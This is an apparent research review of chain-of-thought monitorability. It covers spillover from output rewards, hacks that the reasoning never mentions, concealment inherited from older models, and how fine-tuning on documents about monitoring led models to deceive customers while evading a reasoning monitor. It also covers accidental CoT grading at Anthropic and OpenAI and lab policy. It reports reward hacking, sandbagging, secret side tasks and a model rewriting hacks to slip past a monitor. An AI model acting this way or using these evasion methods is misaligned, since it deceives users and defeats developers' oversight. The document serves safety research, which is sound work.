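Even if no monitor reads a model's chain of thought, training can change what the model writes there. The laboratory still rewards the model's outputs, often trains it on text written by earlier models, and may include documents about monitoring in the training data.

### How a reward on outputs reaches the reasoning

Spillover is a change in the chain of thought that comes from rewards on the output alone. The usual training algorithm makes it likely. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use a version in which each update changes the model's weights in proportion to

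Σᵢ Aᵢ · [∇ log π(cᵢ | q) + ∇ log π(oᵢ | q, cᵢ)]

Here q is the prompt, cᵢ is the reasoning in attempt i, oᵢ is the output, and Aᵢ is the attempt's reward minus the average for its group. The first gradient makes the reasoning more likely, and the second makes the output more likely given that reasoning. Only the output determines the reward, but Aᵢ multiplies both gradients, so training reinforces the reasoning along with the output.

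Suppose a monitor reads only the final answers and subtracts 1 unit of reward whenever an answer mentions a shortcut. A model is more likely to mention the shortcut in its answer if it has just discussed it in its reasoning. The numbers below are invented.

| Does the shortcut need written reasoning? | Reasoning | Task success | Answers that mention the shortcut | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
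| No | Discusses the shortcut | 100% | 60% | 0.4 |
| No | Leaves it out | 100% | 10% | 0.9 |
| Yes | Discusses the shortcut | 100% | 60% | 0.4 |
| Yes | Leaves it out | 20% | 10% | 0.1 |

If the model can use the shortcut without reasoning about it, it gets 0.5 more reward when its reasoning doesn't mention the shortcut. A monitor that read the reasoning and subtracted 0.5 for every mention would create the same incentive. If the model needs the reasoning to use the shortcut, leaving it out loses more reward than it gains, so training favours keeping it.

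Removing the reasoning's term from the formula would not fully solve the problem, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. A model that learns to avoid a subject in its answers may start to avoid it in its reasoning too. Yan and Hewitt credit this point to Drori and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought*, which found that reasoning can become harder to monitor simply because one model writes both.

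These two causes need different remedies. A developer could apply the penalty only to the answer's tokens and still train the reasoning on the task reward. That removes the incentive in the table but leaves the shared weights. Using separate networks for the reasoning and the answer would remove the shared weights, but the penalty would still reach the reasoning network unless the developer also withheld it there. A developer would probably need both measures, and two networks cost more to train and run than one.

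Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that obfuscation learned from output supervision can generalise to tasks outside the training. Zhou and Tao cite this result, as do Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. Such generalisation makes spillover harder to manage, because penalising outputs on coding tasks could make a developer lose warnings about misbehaviour on other tasks, where no penalty applied. Skaf and colleagues had already seen a habit spread from penalised names to new ones, but they penalised the reasoning itself.

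Spillover from an output monitor mainly changes propensity. It teaches a model to leave things out where it loses little by doing so, as in the upper half of the table. It also counts as a training signal that rewards evasion, even though the developers meant it to do something else. So the thesis still holds in this case, but people often conclude from it that they need only keep monitors off the chain of thought, and that rule is too weak.

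### Hacks that the reasoning never mentions

Yan and Hewitt went further and trained models with no monitor in the reward. They studied reward misspecification, where the reward favours something other than what the prompt asks for. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it earned reward. In another, the model scored two replies that people had liked equally, and it earned the most reward by giving 0.9 to the reply from Google's Gemini and 0.1 to the one from Anthropic's Claude. In the third, the reward went to programs that passed some but not all of the tests.

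They trained three open models on each task, with three runs per model, and trained control models on the same prompts with the correct reward. GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, then read the reasoning and judged whether each trained model was pursuing the stated aim. The score is the share of the wrongly rewarded models' attempts that GPT-5.6-Luna flagged, multiplied by the share of the control models' attempts that it cleared. The table averages the results for the three models, and its last column refers to a remedy described below.

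| Task | Hacks after training | Monitorability score | Score with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 100% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Scoring two replies | 98% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Coding | 62% | 0.17 | 0.82 |

On average the monitor caught only 18% of the hacks. Some answers were three times the word limit, even though the reasoning before them was mostly about staying within it. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code", which left almost nothing to monitor. A more capable monitor helped a little on two of the tasks. It made no difference when the model was scoring replies, because the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written them.

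In these experiments, an open hack would have earned the same reward as a silent one, so the reward did not favor hiding it. Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that a model reasons mainly about what its prompt asks, while training changes what it does. When they removed the word limit from the prompt, the score still fell for two of the three models, so the effect did not require a direct contradiction between prompt and reward. The score rose for the third model, whose reasoning listed so many topics that the monitor could predict a long answer.

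The title's word "degrades" can mislead, because training itself created most of these hacks and the models usually had no earlier habit of mentioning them. The coding runs where the reasoning collapsed are a clearer case of loss. The other results show that a model can learn a new behaviour without ever developing a habit of writing about it.

Other work suggests the same. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), an earlier experiment found that rewarding outcomes made a model exploit a flaw more often without making it more likely to mention the flaw. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that models which handle both images and text often reasoned less faithfully as training for accuracy continued. Giving credit only when the reasoning supported a correct answer helped keep the reasoning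 and answer consistent. But the reward then depends again on judging the reasoning, and the researchers also saw training collapse, with models relying on shortcuts.

Nothing here suggests that the models got better at hiding reasoning they needed. Neither preferring Gemini nor writing too much requires a long calculation. In one check, Yan and Hewitt gave the hacking models' reasoning to the original model, which had never learned the hacks, and let it finish the answer. On the word-limit task, it went over the limit about as often as it did when given reasoning that openly stated the aim. The long list of topics in the reasoning was enough to produce a long answer. The monitor could read that list and only had to infer that a long answer would follow.

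The proposed remedy, reward description training, is meant to get the model to say what it is being rewarded for. Developers can use it without knowing what is wrong with the reward. They first run the training once, saving outputs and their rewards. Another language model looks at the prompts where rewards varied most and writes eight descriptions of what the reward seems to favour. The developers try adding each description to the original model's prompt and keep the one that increases its reward most. Then they train again from the start with that description in half of the prompts, but update the model as though the description had never been there. This teaches the model to supply the description itself in its reasoning.

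The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%. One coding model now wrote in its reasoning that it needed to produce a buggy solution. When Yan and Hewitt gave the original model such reasoning on the coding task, it hacked an average of 28 percentage points more often than after the ordinary reasoning, so the added sentences seem to influence the model's behavior as well as describe it. Hacking fell only from 87% to 79% of attempts. False alarms also increased on models trained with the correct reward, especially on the reply-scoring task, where an accurate description of the reward sounded suspicious. Developers can use the method to detect a flawed reward, but they still have to fix it.

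Monitoring failed in most cases even though no signal rewarded evasion, which is awkward for the thesis. It failed because the models had no need or habit of discussing the hacks, so the result shows what they tend to do and doesn't test whether they can conceal hacks.

### Reasoning inherited from earlier models

Developers often fine-tune a new model on text that older models produced. By learning to predict this text, the new model can pick up how the older models reason as well as what they know. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer notes that OpenAI sometimes trains models this way and suspects that later models may inherit unmonitorable reasoning from earlier ones. OpenAI staff might find it very hard to discover afterwards what had shaped the older model's reasoning. The reviewer considers it very plausible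 that inheritance and spillover affect monitorability more than small amounts of accidental grading do, but did not measure either effect.

Experiments support parts of this suspicion. The closest measurement comes from METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models. Its researchers had models answer questions, edited the reasoning to follow an instruction about style, and fine-tuned four models on about 950 of these examples. By the first checkpoint, after 240 examples, all four were substantially better at following such instructions in their reasoning. They also improved on CoT-Control, a separate test from OpenAI, where OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models gained more than the Qwen models.

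That is a change in ability, and it took very little data. The result fits OpenAI's later finding that model-generated data can increase controllability. But METR's researchers deliberately edited the reasoning to show control, while the inheritance Redwood describes would pass on habits that nobody chose or noticed.

It is less clear whether such habits survive the transfer. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) compared several ways of training a student model on a teacher's output. A teacher that had trained on questions from a science benchmark improved its students' scores on that benchmark, even when the students trained only on number sequences the teacher had written. Other properties of the teacher survived some kinds of transfer but not others. So a laboratory can't assume that harmless-looking data carries none of a teacher's traits, or that it carries all of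 them.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) looked at reasoning more directly, in a small test on 128 traces. After fine-tuning on the teacher's traces, the student's attention focused more on the sentences that the teacher's attention focused on. The student had apparently learned which steps to rely on as well as how to phrase them. None of these studies measured concealment. A direct test would train two teachers from the same starting model, one against a reasoning monitor, and compare how openly their students discuss a hack that appears in neither set of training texts.

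Filtering training data can add to the problem. Suppose an older model produces 1,000 traces, 100 of which contain a hack. The reasoning mentions the hack in 90 of them, and a monitor removes exactly those 90. A new model then trains on the remaining 910 traces, which include only 10 hacks, none of them mentioned in the reasoning. This selection favours concealment as a penalty would, even though no reward was involved.

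A reader of the Redwood review also suggested that fine-tuning on the older model's reasoning might do harm even if that model was perfectly monitorable. Examples of tidy reasoning could teach a model to make its chain of thought look nice, when it might otherwise have written down something worrying. The reader doubted that this matters much, because a model without such examples would probably start out reasoning in the style of ordinary answers, which is no more revealing.

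A model trained on an older model's text could easily inherit its silence, because silence is a matter of style. It might also inherit more demanding skills if the older model had them. Schulz and colleagues taught some models steganographic reasoning from supervised examples. An older model with that skill would supply many such examples, so its successor would not need to discover the skill itself. No one has observed the skill in a production model, so for now this possibility is a reason to check older models before using their text.

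Fine-tuning rewards a model for matching its examples, so it rewards concealment when the examples contain it. The original signal for that concealment may have come from a training run several models earlier, and a developer who inspects only the current reward would miss it. The thesis therefore holds here only if "some training signal" includes the training of a model's predecessors.

### Documents about a monitor

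The hardest case for the thesis involves no reward and no examples of concealed reasoning. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026), in *Training on documents about monitoring leads to CoT obfuscation*, fine-tuned models on invented documents to give them new beliefs. The first set of documents taught the models to hide known product defects from customers. One copy of each model was then trained on more documents of the same kind. Another copy was trained on an equal number of documents about a monitor that checked its chain of thought for signs of this behaviour, and learned from them that detection would lead to shutdown.

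For all eight models tested, undetected deception was more common in the copy that had read about the monitor. With GPT-OSS-120B, it rose from 3.1% to 50.9% of cases with a defect. The next table gives the same model's results as shares of all cases, including those without a defect.

| Documents | Deceived and caught | Deceived and missed | Deceived when unable to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
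| Hiding defects only | 44.7% | 1.7% | 10.5% |
| Hiding defects, then the monitor | 12.0% | 25.7% | 16.6% |

The monitor caught 96% of the first copy's deceptions and 32% of the second's. The second copy deceived customers in about 38% of cases, compared with about 17% when it couldn't reason at all (see the last column), which suggests it hadn't merely stopped using its reasoning. Haskins and colleagues conclude that the model used its reasoning to deceive better while keeping that reasoning hard to detect.

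Another language model judged whether each chain of thought could have come from a case with no defect. It ruled this out for 93.8% of the first copy's reasoning, but only 38.4% of the second's. The second copy tended to write in general terms about what information it should share with the customer. This general discussion seems to have made deception more likely, so the second copy did more than leave a sentence out. But this is far from steganographic reasoning, because the model could remember the defect without calculating anything about it in the text.

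A harder task limited the effect. The model had to construct a complete command for stealing login credentials, so it had more need to reason about what it was doing. On the turns where it constructed the command, the documents about the monitor lowered GPT-OSS-120B's detection rate by 7.4%. The drop was 22.5% on the other turns, where the model only had to leave out unnecessary mentions of a plan it was not yet carrying out.

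Models that controlled their reasoning better in ordinary tests also concealed more after reading about the monitor. The correlation across the eight models was 0.80, and it rose to 0.90 when Haskins and colleagues left out instructions about individual characters, such as which letters to capitalise. Eight models is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that the documents gave the models a reason to use an ability they already had. If so, the same documents would affect a model like Astra more than the models of early 2026.

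A commenter on the post suggested that the models might have had no hidden aim. They had learned a company policy against revealing internal information to outsiders, and once they believed that someone else was reading their reasoning, they might have applied the policy there too. The commenter pointed out that the researchers had not examined the models' activations, which might show whether a model still used its knowledge of the defect or had stopped considering it. The monitor loses the evidence whether or not the model has a hidden aim, but a model following a confidentiality rule would probably be easier to correct, for instance by telling it that the rule doesn't apply to the monitor.

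Another team, Anwar and colleagues, replicated the result with GPT-OSS-120B on 200 new scenarios. The original model denied a defect in 0.7% of the relevant cases, and the model trained on the documents did so in 55.6%. A monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. Further training could largely reverse the effect.

Haskins and colleagues also made the reward depend on a monitor, to test whether knowing about it changed what a model learned from reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on programming problems it could pass by rewriting the tests, and reduced its reward when the monitor detected reasoning about this. Copies given documents about this monitor learned undetected hacking roughly 40% faster than the others, averaged over five runs, although both groups began at similar rates. Penalties from a monitor and documents about monitoring can therefore reinforce each other.

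The original document experiment is a counterexample to the simple form of the thesis. The models learned to predict text that described an incentive, and they acted on that incentive even though no training signal scored their reasoning. The training mainly changed the models' propensity to hide their reasoning. The effect on the harder task was small, so there is little evidence that reading about a monitor teaches a model to hide reasoning it needs for the task.

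Haskins and colleagues say their work demonstrates that such concealment can emerge, but is not evidence that it is likely in today's models. Ordinary training data contains real discussions of monitoring, but they are scattered among far more text on other subjects, whereas the models in this study were trained on one consistent story again and again. The researchers acknowledge this difference, and add that their monitor was simpler than the best real systems and that the models may have learned only to avoid certain concepts. They still suggest keeping documents about monitoring out of pretraining data, or reducing models' control over their reasoning.

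## What happened when labs graded reasoning by accident?

Anthropic and OpenAI both aim to keep the chain of thought out of the reward. In 2026, both disclosed that errors had let graders, the programs and models that set the reward, read the reasoning of production models during reinforcement learning. Most experiments on training against monitors use small models and expose every attempt to the monitor. These accidents involved some of the most capable models but affected only a small share of their training, so they are a rough test of what limited exposure does.

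### The leaks at Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that reward code had received the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of problems in science, technology and mathematics. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic didn't report the share of episodes for those models. Redwood Research later applied the 8% figure to all three models.

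There had been earlier lapses. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the reasoning of Opus 4 was also exposed to oversight during training, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. A separate error later exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Between those two incidents, Anthropic (2025) amended the system card for Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. The word "continued" is hard to reconcile with Redwood Research's account of Opus 4.

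Anthropic published new estimates in its August 2026 risk report, which thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes and describes as lower bounds:

| Model | Share of training episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% from April. The new estimates count only exposed episodes that Anthropic trained on, which may explain the difference, or Anthropic may have corrected its count. More seriously, the problem extended to four more models. Anthropic said it had thought almost every source of leakage was removed before it found more.

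Exposing a model's reasoning to a grader does not always put pressure on that reasoning. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of Redwood Research's post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, objected that rewards for tasks like these depend on whether the model completed the task, so its reasoning would not have mattered. That is correct if a program only checks that a spreadsheet contains the right total, because the reward is the same whatever the model wrote beforehand. But someone pointed out in reply that the instructions for a reward model often include general standards of behaviour, and a grader following them would mark down a stated intention to cheat.

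Anthropic's account partly supports the reply. In some cases the graders that saw the reasoning included preference models, which score a response by how good it seems overall. The leak therefore probably put some pressure on the reasoning, but in fewer episodes than the headline figures suggest.

### What changed in Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the error had affected the model's ability to keep secrets. One of its tests, SHADE-Arena, measures whether a model can complete a secret side task alongside an ordinary one without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic called this a modest but notable change in the ability to control the chain of thought.

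According to thezvi, by August Anthropic believed the leak had made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor, as reflected in SHADE-Arena, but it saw no evidence that the model's reasoning had become less faithful.

The SHADE-Arena result only weakly supports that conclusion. Mythos Preview was also far more capable than Opus 4.6, and greater capability could have raised the score without any leak. Separating the two causes would require training a second copy of the model without the error. Anthropic's other tests don't show a consistent gain. On Minimal-LinuxBench, another test with a secret side task, Mythos Preview scored slightly above or slightly below Claude Opus, depending on the setting. When an investigating agent tried to extract a password over a long conversation, Mythos Preview kept the secret less reliably than Opus 4.6, which had much less exposed training. A general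 improvement at keeping secrets should have raised scores on all three tests.

The model's written reasoning also seems to have remained useful to a reader. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did no worse. Paraphrasing should have destroyed some of the information in a private code, so the leak does not appear to have produced encoded reasoning in mathematics. The model could also solve much harder mathematics problems with a chain of thought than without one, which suggests the leak did not remove its need to write out its reasoning.

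Anthropic could have measured the upper limit of the model's secret-keeping by training the model directly against a monitor that reads its reasoning. It chose not to because it believed this would produce unrealistically high scores. The company therefore expected, but did not show, that such training would teach the model to evade the company's test.

A related experiment gave Mythos Preview feedback from a monitor without changing its weights. Anthropic took records of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably caught and asked the model to rewrite them to make the monitor less likely to flag them. With a single try, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack still triggered enough flags for Anthropic to treat it as a severe issue. With up to 50 tries and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. The longer procedure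 allowed both more attempts and more feedback, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. It suggests that a capable model that evades a monitor poorly at first can improve quickly when it sees how the monitor responds.

### OpenAI's investigation

In its post about Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this kind of pressure. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. It had built a system to automatically detect grading of the chain of thought, and a scan of earlier training runs found several cases. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. According to Redwood Research's review of the investigation, the graders were language models that read the record of an attempt and gave it a score, which was used in calculating the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored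 1.5% of attempts.

As one of several checks for damage, OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. They agreed about as often as pairs of graders that could not see the reasoning and had slightly different prompts. Seeing the reasoning therefore affected grades about as much as a small change in the prompt.

OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score, like the one it reported for GPT-6 Astra, and the score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and found no effect on the score. This repeat is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in any of the incidents, but OpenAI did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

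In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought, for example to make the reasoning sound more confident. This training was not enough to change the properties it measured, though all but one of the experiments applied pressure to more samples than the accident had in any released model. OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading probably had no substantial effect.

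The reviewer mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have added. In a hypothetical example, if the disclosure alone had raised someone's estimate of a risk from 1% to 2%, OpenAI's evidence would lower it to 1.2%.

### How large a small dose can be

The remaining concern comes partly from the size of the training runs. The review suggests that graders with slightly different prompts might disagree in 3% of cases, so a comparison between them could easily miss an effect if seeing the reasoning changes only 1% of scores. Such a weak effect would hardly matter in a small experiment, but in a production run it could influence a great many attempts.

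The number of attempts in which the reasoning changes the reward is

D = N · s · r

where N is the total number of attempts, s is the share scored by a grader that can see the reasoning, and r is the share of those whose score changes because of it.

In a hypothetical example from Redwood Research's review, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the attempts scored by the exposed grader, and the grader lowers the reward for only those attempts. The affected share of all attempts would be 0.015 × 0.001, or 1.5 in 100,000. The review gives this as 1.5e-4, which is ten times too high. That figure would be right if the reasoning changed the score in 1% of exposed attempts, a case the review also considers.

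The next table compares the two cases. It uses the review's guess that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, and an invented average of 20,000 tokens per attempt, which gives 500 million attempts.

| Exposed attempts whose score changes | Share of all attempts | Number of attempts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5 in 100,000 | 7,500 | 150 million |
| 1% | 1.5 in 10,000 | 75,000 | 1.5 billion |

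Even 7,500 attempts could be enough to matter. In the packing experiment by Schulz and colleagues, a large Qwen model learned to compute inside other text in fewer than 2,000 attempts, and learning to leave out a remark should be much easier. However, that model trained on nothing else, while the penalties in this example would be scattered among hundreds of millions of attempts that train other behavior. If the model mentioned its goals equally often throughout training, 98.5% of those mentions would also go unpunished.

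The review assumes that the effect of weak pressure on a model's reasoning accumulates in proportion to its strength. If the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth of the spread in rewards, then training on N attempts would change the reasoning about as much as training on N/10,000 attempts where the reasoning accounts for all of the spread. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against this assumption but expects the companies' own training teams to know much more. OpenAI did not reveal how much reinforcement learning it had used, because the figure is commercially sensitive. The reviewer considers this the most important omission from OpenAI's account.

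OpenAI's deliberate experiments partly address the worry about scale, since most of them exposed more samples than the accidents did. But some features of the reasoning may change faster than others. A grader can react to a confident tone in almost any attempt, while it can react to an admission only when the model makes one. On the other hand, a model may need few penalties to drop a remark that doesn't help it finish the task. The reviewer therefore asked OpenAI to repeat the experiments with rare statements about misaligned goals.

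The amounts of accidental grading at the two companies are hard to compare. The share of attempts affected was at least three times as high for Mythos Preview as for GPT-5.4 Thinking. But the total amounts of training and the sensitivity of the graders are unknown, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's 1.5% refers to all of the model's reinforcement learning or only part of it.

### Why the average can miss a rare admission

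OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* reports a monitorability score that combines results from many tests. OpenAI has released datasets and code for the tests, although some tests depend on private or restricted data. It has also added GPT-5.4 Thinking's results to the model's system card. Redwood Research found no major problems with the method.

A model could stop mentioning a misaligned goal and still get the same score on many of the tests. Those tests measure something else, such as whether the model says that a hint influenced its answer, and the model could still write about hints as openly as before.

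A test that included such admissions could also miss their loss if it reported only an average. Suppose a model makes five admissions in 5,000 attempts before training and none afterwards. The share of revealing attempts falls by 0.1 percentage points. A success rate of 80% measured on 5,000 attempts has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the drop would be too small to distinguish from noise. Counting the admissions separately would make the loss easier to detect, because a model that still averaged one admission per 1,000 attempts would have less than a 1% chance of making none in 5,000.

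OpenAI may already have evidence of this kind. The reviewer thinks OpenAI's staff, or models searching for anomalies, might well have noticed if one attempt in a thousand mentioned alarming goals. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the grading had made the models suppress such statements or other concerning ones.

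How convincing this is depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. Redwood Research finds the conclusion very reasonable if the undisclosed details support it. If OpenAI had chosen what to report to reassure people, the published evidence would not be convincing at all. The 80% judgment lies between these positions and is based mostly on claims that OpenAI backed with evidence. OpenAI showed the reviewer an early draft and added answers to the most important questions before publishing, which is a modest reason to trust it.

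### Evidence about goals and detection of acts

Even if the models did stop making some rare admissions, Redwood Research argues that this would harm evidence about alignment more than it would harm control. Developers who want to know whether a model is aligned look for anything that reveals its goals, including remarks it had no need to make. A monitor used for control only has to detect when the model is trying to do something dangerous.

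Suppose a model has the goal of getting more access to its developer's computers and occasionally mentions this while working on unrelated spreadsheets. These remarks don't help with the spreadsheets, so training can remove them without hurting the model's performance. Staff who later read thousands of transcripts will find nothing alarming and may conclude that the model is well aligned. But if the model ever acts on that goal in a way that requires written reasoning, a monitor will probably still detect the plan.

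This protection has gaps. Some harmful acts need little planning. Anthropic's example is subtle sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it could. Mistaken confidence in a model's alignment could also weaken control, because a developer might give the model more access or watch it less closely. OpenAI's safety case for GPT-6 Astra relies on alignment as the main protection in a large public release, so losing evidence about alignment would be serious even if monitors still caught most dangerous acts.

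Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete account of its reasoning. It relies more on a weaker claim, that Mythos Preview does not seem able to reliably hide its reasoning when it has to work through several steps in text. According to thezvi, Anthropic similarly starts its August report from the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and concedes that many of its other arguments would fail if this were wrong. An accident that taught a model to hide necessary reasoning would therefore damage Anthropic's case much more than one that taught it to leave out incidental remarks.

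### Greenblatt's view of what the training changed

In an appendix to Redwood Research's post on Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks that training against the chain of thought mostly changes a model's propensities, and does much less to help it hide reasoning it needs. The paraphrase test on Mythos Preview fits this view, as do the experiments in which models learned to leave things out much more easily than they learned to disguise computation.

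The rise in SHADE-Arena success is harder to interpret because it can reflect two abilities that Anthropic did not try to separate. Anthropic calls them opaque reasoning, which means doing a task without relying on readable reasoning about it, and secret-keeping, which means not mentioning the task. Mythos Preview may have reached a 3.8% success rate because it had become better at controlling what it writes, or because it could do more of the side task without writing. Neither would require it to hide reasoning it needed, so the result is compatible with Greenblatt's view but does little to confirm it.

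Greenblatt also guesses that Claude models put much less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible. He puts more weight on spillover from rewards on the output than on accidentally grading the reasoning, and finds it plausible that reasoning copied from older models contributes too.

Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities. Mythos Preview sometimes writes text that resembles its private reasoning in its replies to users, so rewards on those replies could also shape the reasoning. Its early training also used transcripts from previous Claude models, which had learned from older ones, and some of the earliest models in that chain had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. This supports the guess by a member of Chen's team that training pressure on earlier Claude models might explain Sonnet 3.7's unusually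 high controllability, although Anthropic doesn't name the models. It also makes Mythos Preview a poor test of the effect of a small amount of accidental grading, because that grading may have added to habits the model already had.

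## How should labs use monitors in training?

OpenAI and Anthropic both decided not to grade their models' reasoning, then did so by accident. A lab therefore needs a rule for how it may use a monitor's verdicts and a way to check that its training follows the rule. The table compares four practices, which a lab can combine.

| Practice | What it prevents | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
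| Keep every monitor out of the reward | Direct pressure to evade a monitor | Hacks that pass the task's own tests keep their reward | Reasoning can become less revealing for other reasons |
| Penalise outputs, with the reasoning hidden from graders | Reward for hacks that are visible in the output | Graders miss hacks that only the reasoning reveals | Spillover into the reasoning |
| Train against some monitors and hold others back | Some of the misbehaviour that the training monitors catch | The training monitors' scores become poor evidence | Evasion may carry over to the other monitors |
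| Use monitors to find faulty tasks, then repair them | Reward for a known hack, whether open or concealed | Staff time and delays to training | Flaws that nobody finds |

### Where the verdict goes

Labs would find it hard to keep literally every monitor out of the reward. A grader that marks down a dishonest answer is already a monitor of outputs, so excluding all monitors leaves only tests of task success, which can have flaws that a model learns to exploit. Keeping monitors out of the reward also doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that monitoring the chain of thought will probably get harder even if everyone tries as hard as is plausible.

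If graders see only the output, an admission of cheating in the reasoning can't directly lower the reward. But the graders also lose evidence. Without the reasoning, OpenAI's coding monitor caught only 60% of the instances of two common cheats. With a task reward of 1 and a penalty of 1, a cheat would earn 0.40 on average, more than an honest approach that works three times in ten. A penalty of 2 would lower the cheat's average to −0.20, but it would also double the reward lost to each false alarm.

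Repairing the task avoids this trade-off. If a model passes by overwriting the tests, engineers can make the test files read-only. The hack then earns no reward whether or not the model mentions it, so the reward no longer favours concealing it. Repairs guided by a monitor still leave the hacks it misses, but engineers can find some of those by reviewing tasks before any model trains on them, which doesn't depend on what a model reveals.

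### What the companies have committed to

In 2025, Baker and colleagues recommended that developers not put strong optimization pressure on the chain of thought of frontier models, at least until researchers find a way to do so without teaching concealment. OpenAI has kept to this position. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that the company aims to avoid putting strong pressure directly on the reasoning, which leaves room for weak or indirect pressure. They also promise monitorability results for future frontier reasoning models as long as the chain of thought remains an important layer of OpenAI's safety strategy.

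*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument about risk, backed by evidence, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it is working towards that standard.

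OpenAI's guidelines state that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also recommends adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment, and cleaning the training data with AI agents and manual review. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they do not seem to cover reasoning habits that a model inherits from older models' text.

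OpenAI uses monitors extensively without including their output in the reward. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a reviewer model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system covers all frontier reinforcement learning runs. In September, the system flagged a model that had reached the live internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

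Stopping a run because of a monitor is also selection, since the company may then continue from a version that the monitor did not flag. But choosing among a few saved versions gives a model far less opportunity to learn the monitor's weaknesses than a penalty on every attempt.

OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases. Anthropic also says it does not train on the chain of thought, but it seems to depend on that text less. According to Redwood Research, the claims in Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on chain-of-thought monitorability when the Mythos Preview error came to light, so preserving it was not a top priority. But Anthropic's case still depends on its models being poor at covert action, and training against a reasoning monitor could make them better at it, so the difference between the companies is smaller than it appears.

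Several Google DeepMind researchers, including co-founder Shane Legg, co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. This shows that some senior staff support preserving monitorability, but a joint research paper does not commit the company to a training policy.

### The case for some monitor training

Some misbehaviour can't be prevented by fixing the training task. Engineers can make a test file read-only, but they can't write a test that recognises every false claim or flattering answer. Without a monitor in the reward, such behaviour may go uncorrected. Goodfire's probes helped train a model to make fewer false claims, and other experiments produced honest models when the detector was good enough and honest work could earn the reward. A company that relies on alignment as its main protection after release also has reason to accept some loss of monitorability if its models really behave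 better.

Once a monitor's score is part of the reward, that score can't show whether the model has learned to evade the monitor, so a lab would keep other monitors out of training to check. Redwood Research argues more generally that developers use measurements of capability and alignment to decide how to proceed, and that accidentally training on those measurements could badly mislead them.

A held-back monitor helps more if it misses different hacks from the monitor used in training. Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of hacks before training. The second will catch about 90% of the hacks that evade the first if their misses are independent, but none if they have the same blind spot. Wong and colleagues found that language-model judges seem to share blind spots, so a probe or a test that the model never sees would probably be a better check on a judge than a second judge would.

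A lab also has to keep the monitor completely separate from training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. This gives early warning, but if staff repeatedly adjust the training until an evaluation improves, the evaluation becomes part of the training. Training on examples that resemble the tests can cause a similar problem. Redwood Research points out that training on honeypots, staged opportunities to misbehave, could make a model better at recognising tests, especially if the developer makes the training examples and the tests in the same way.

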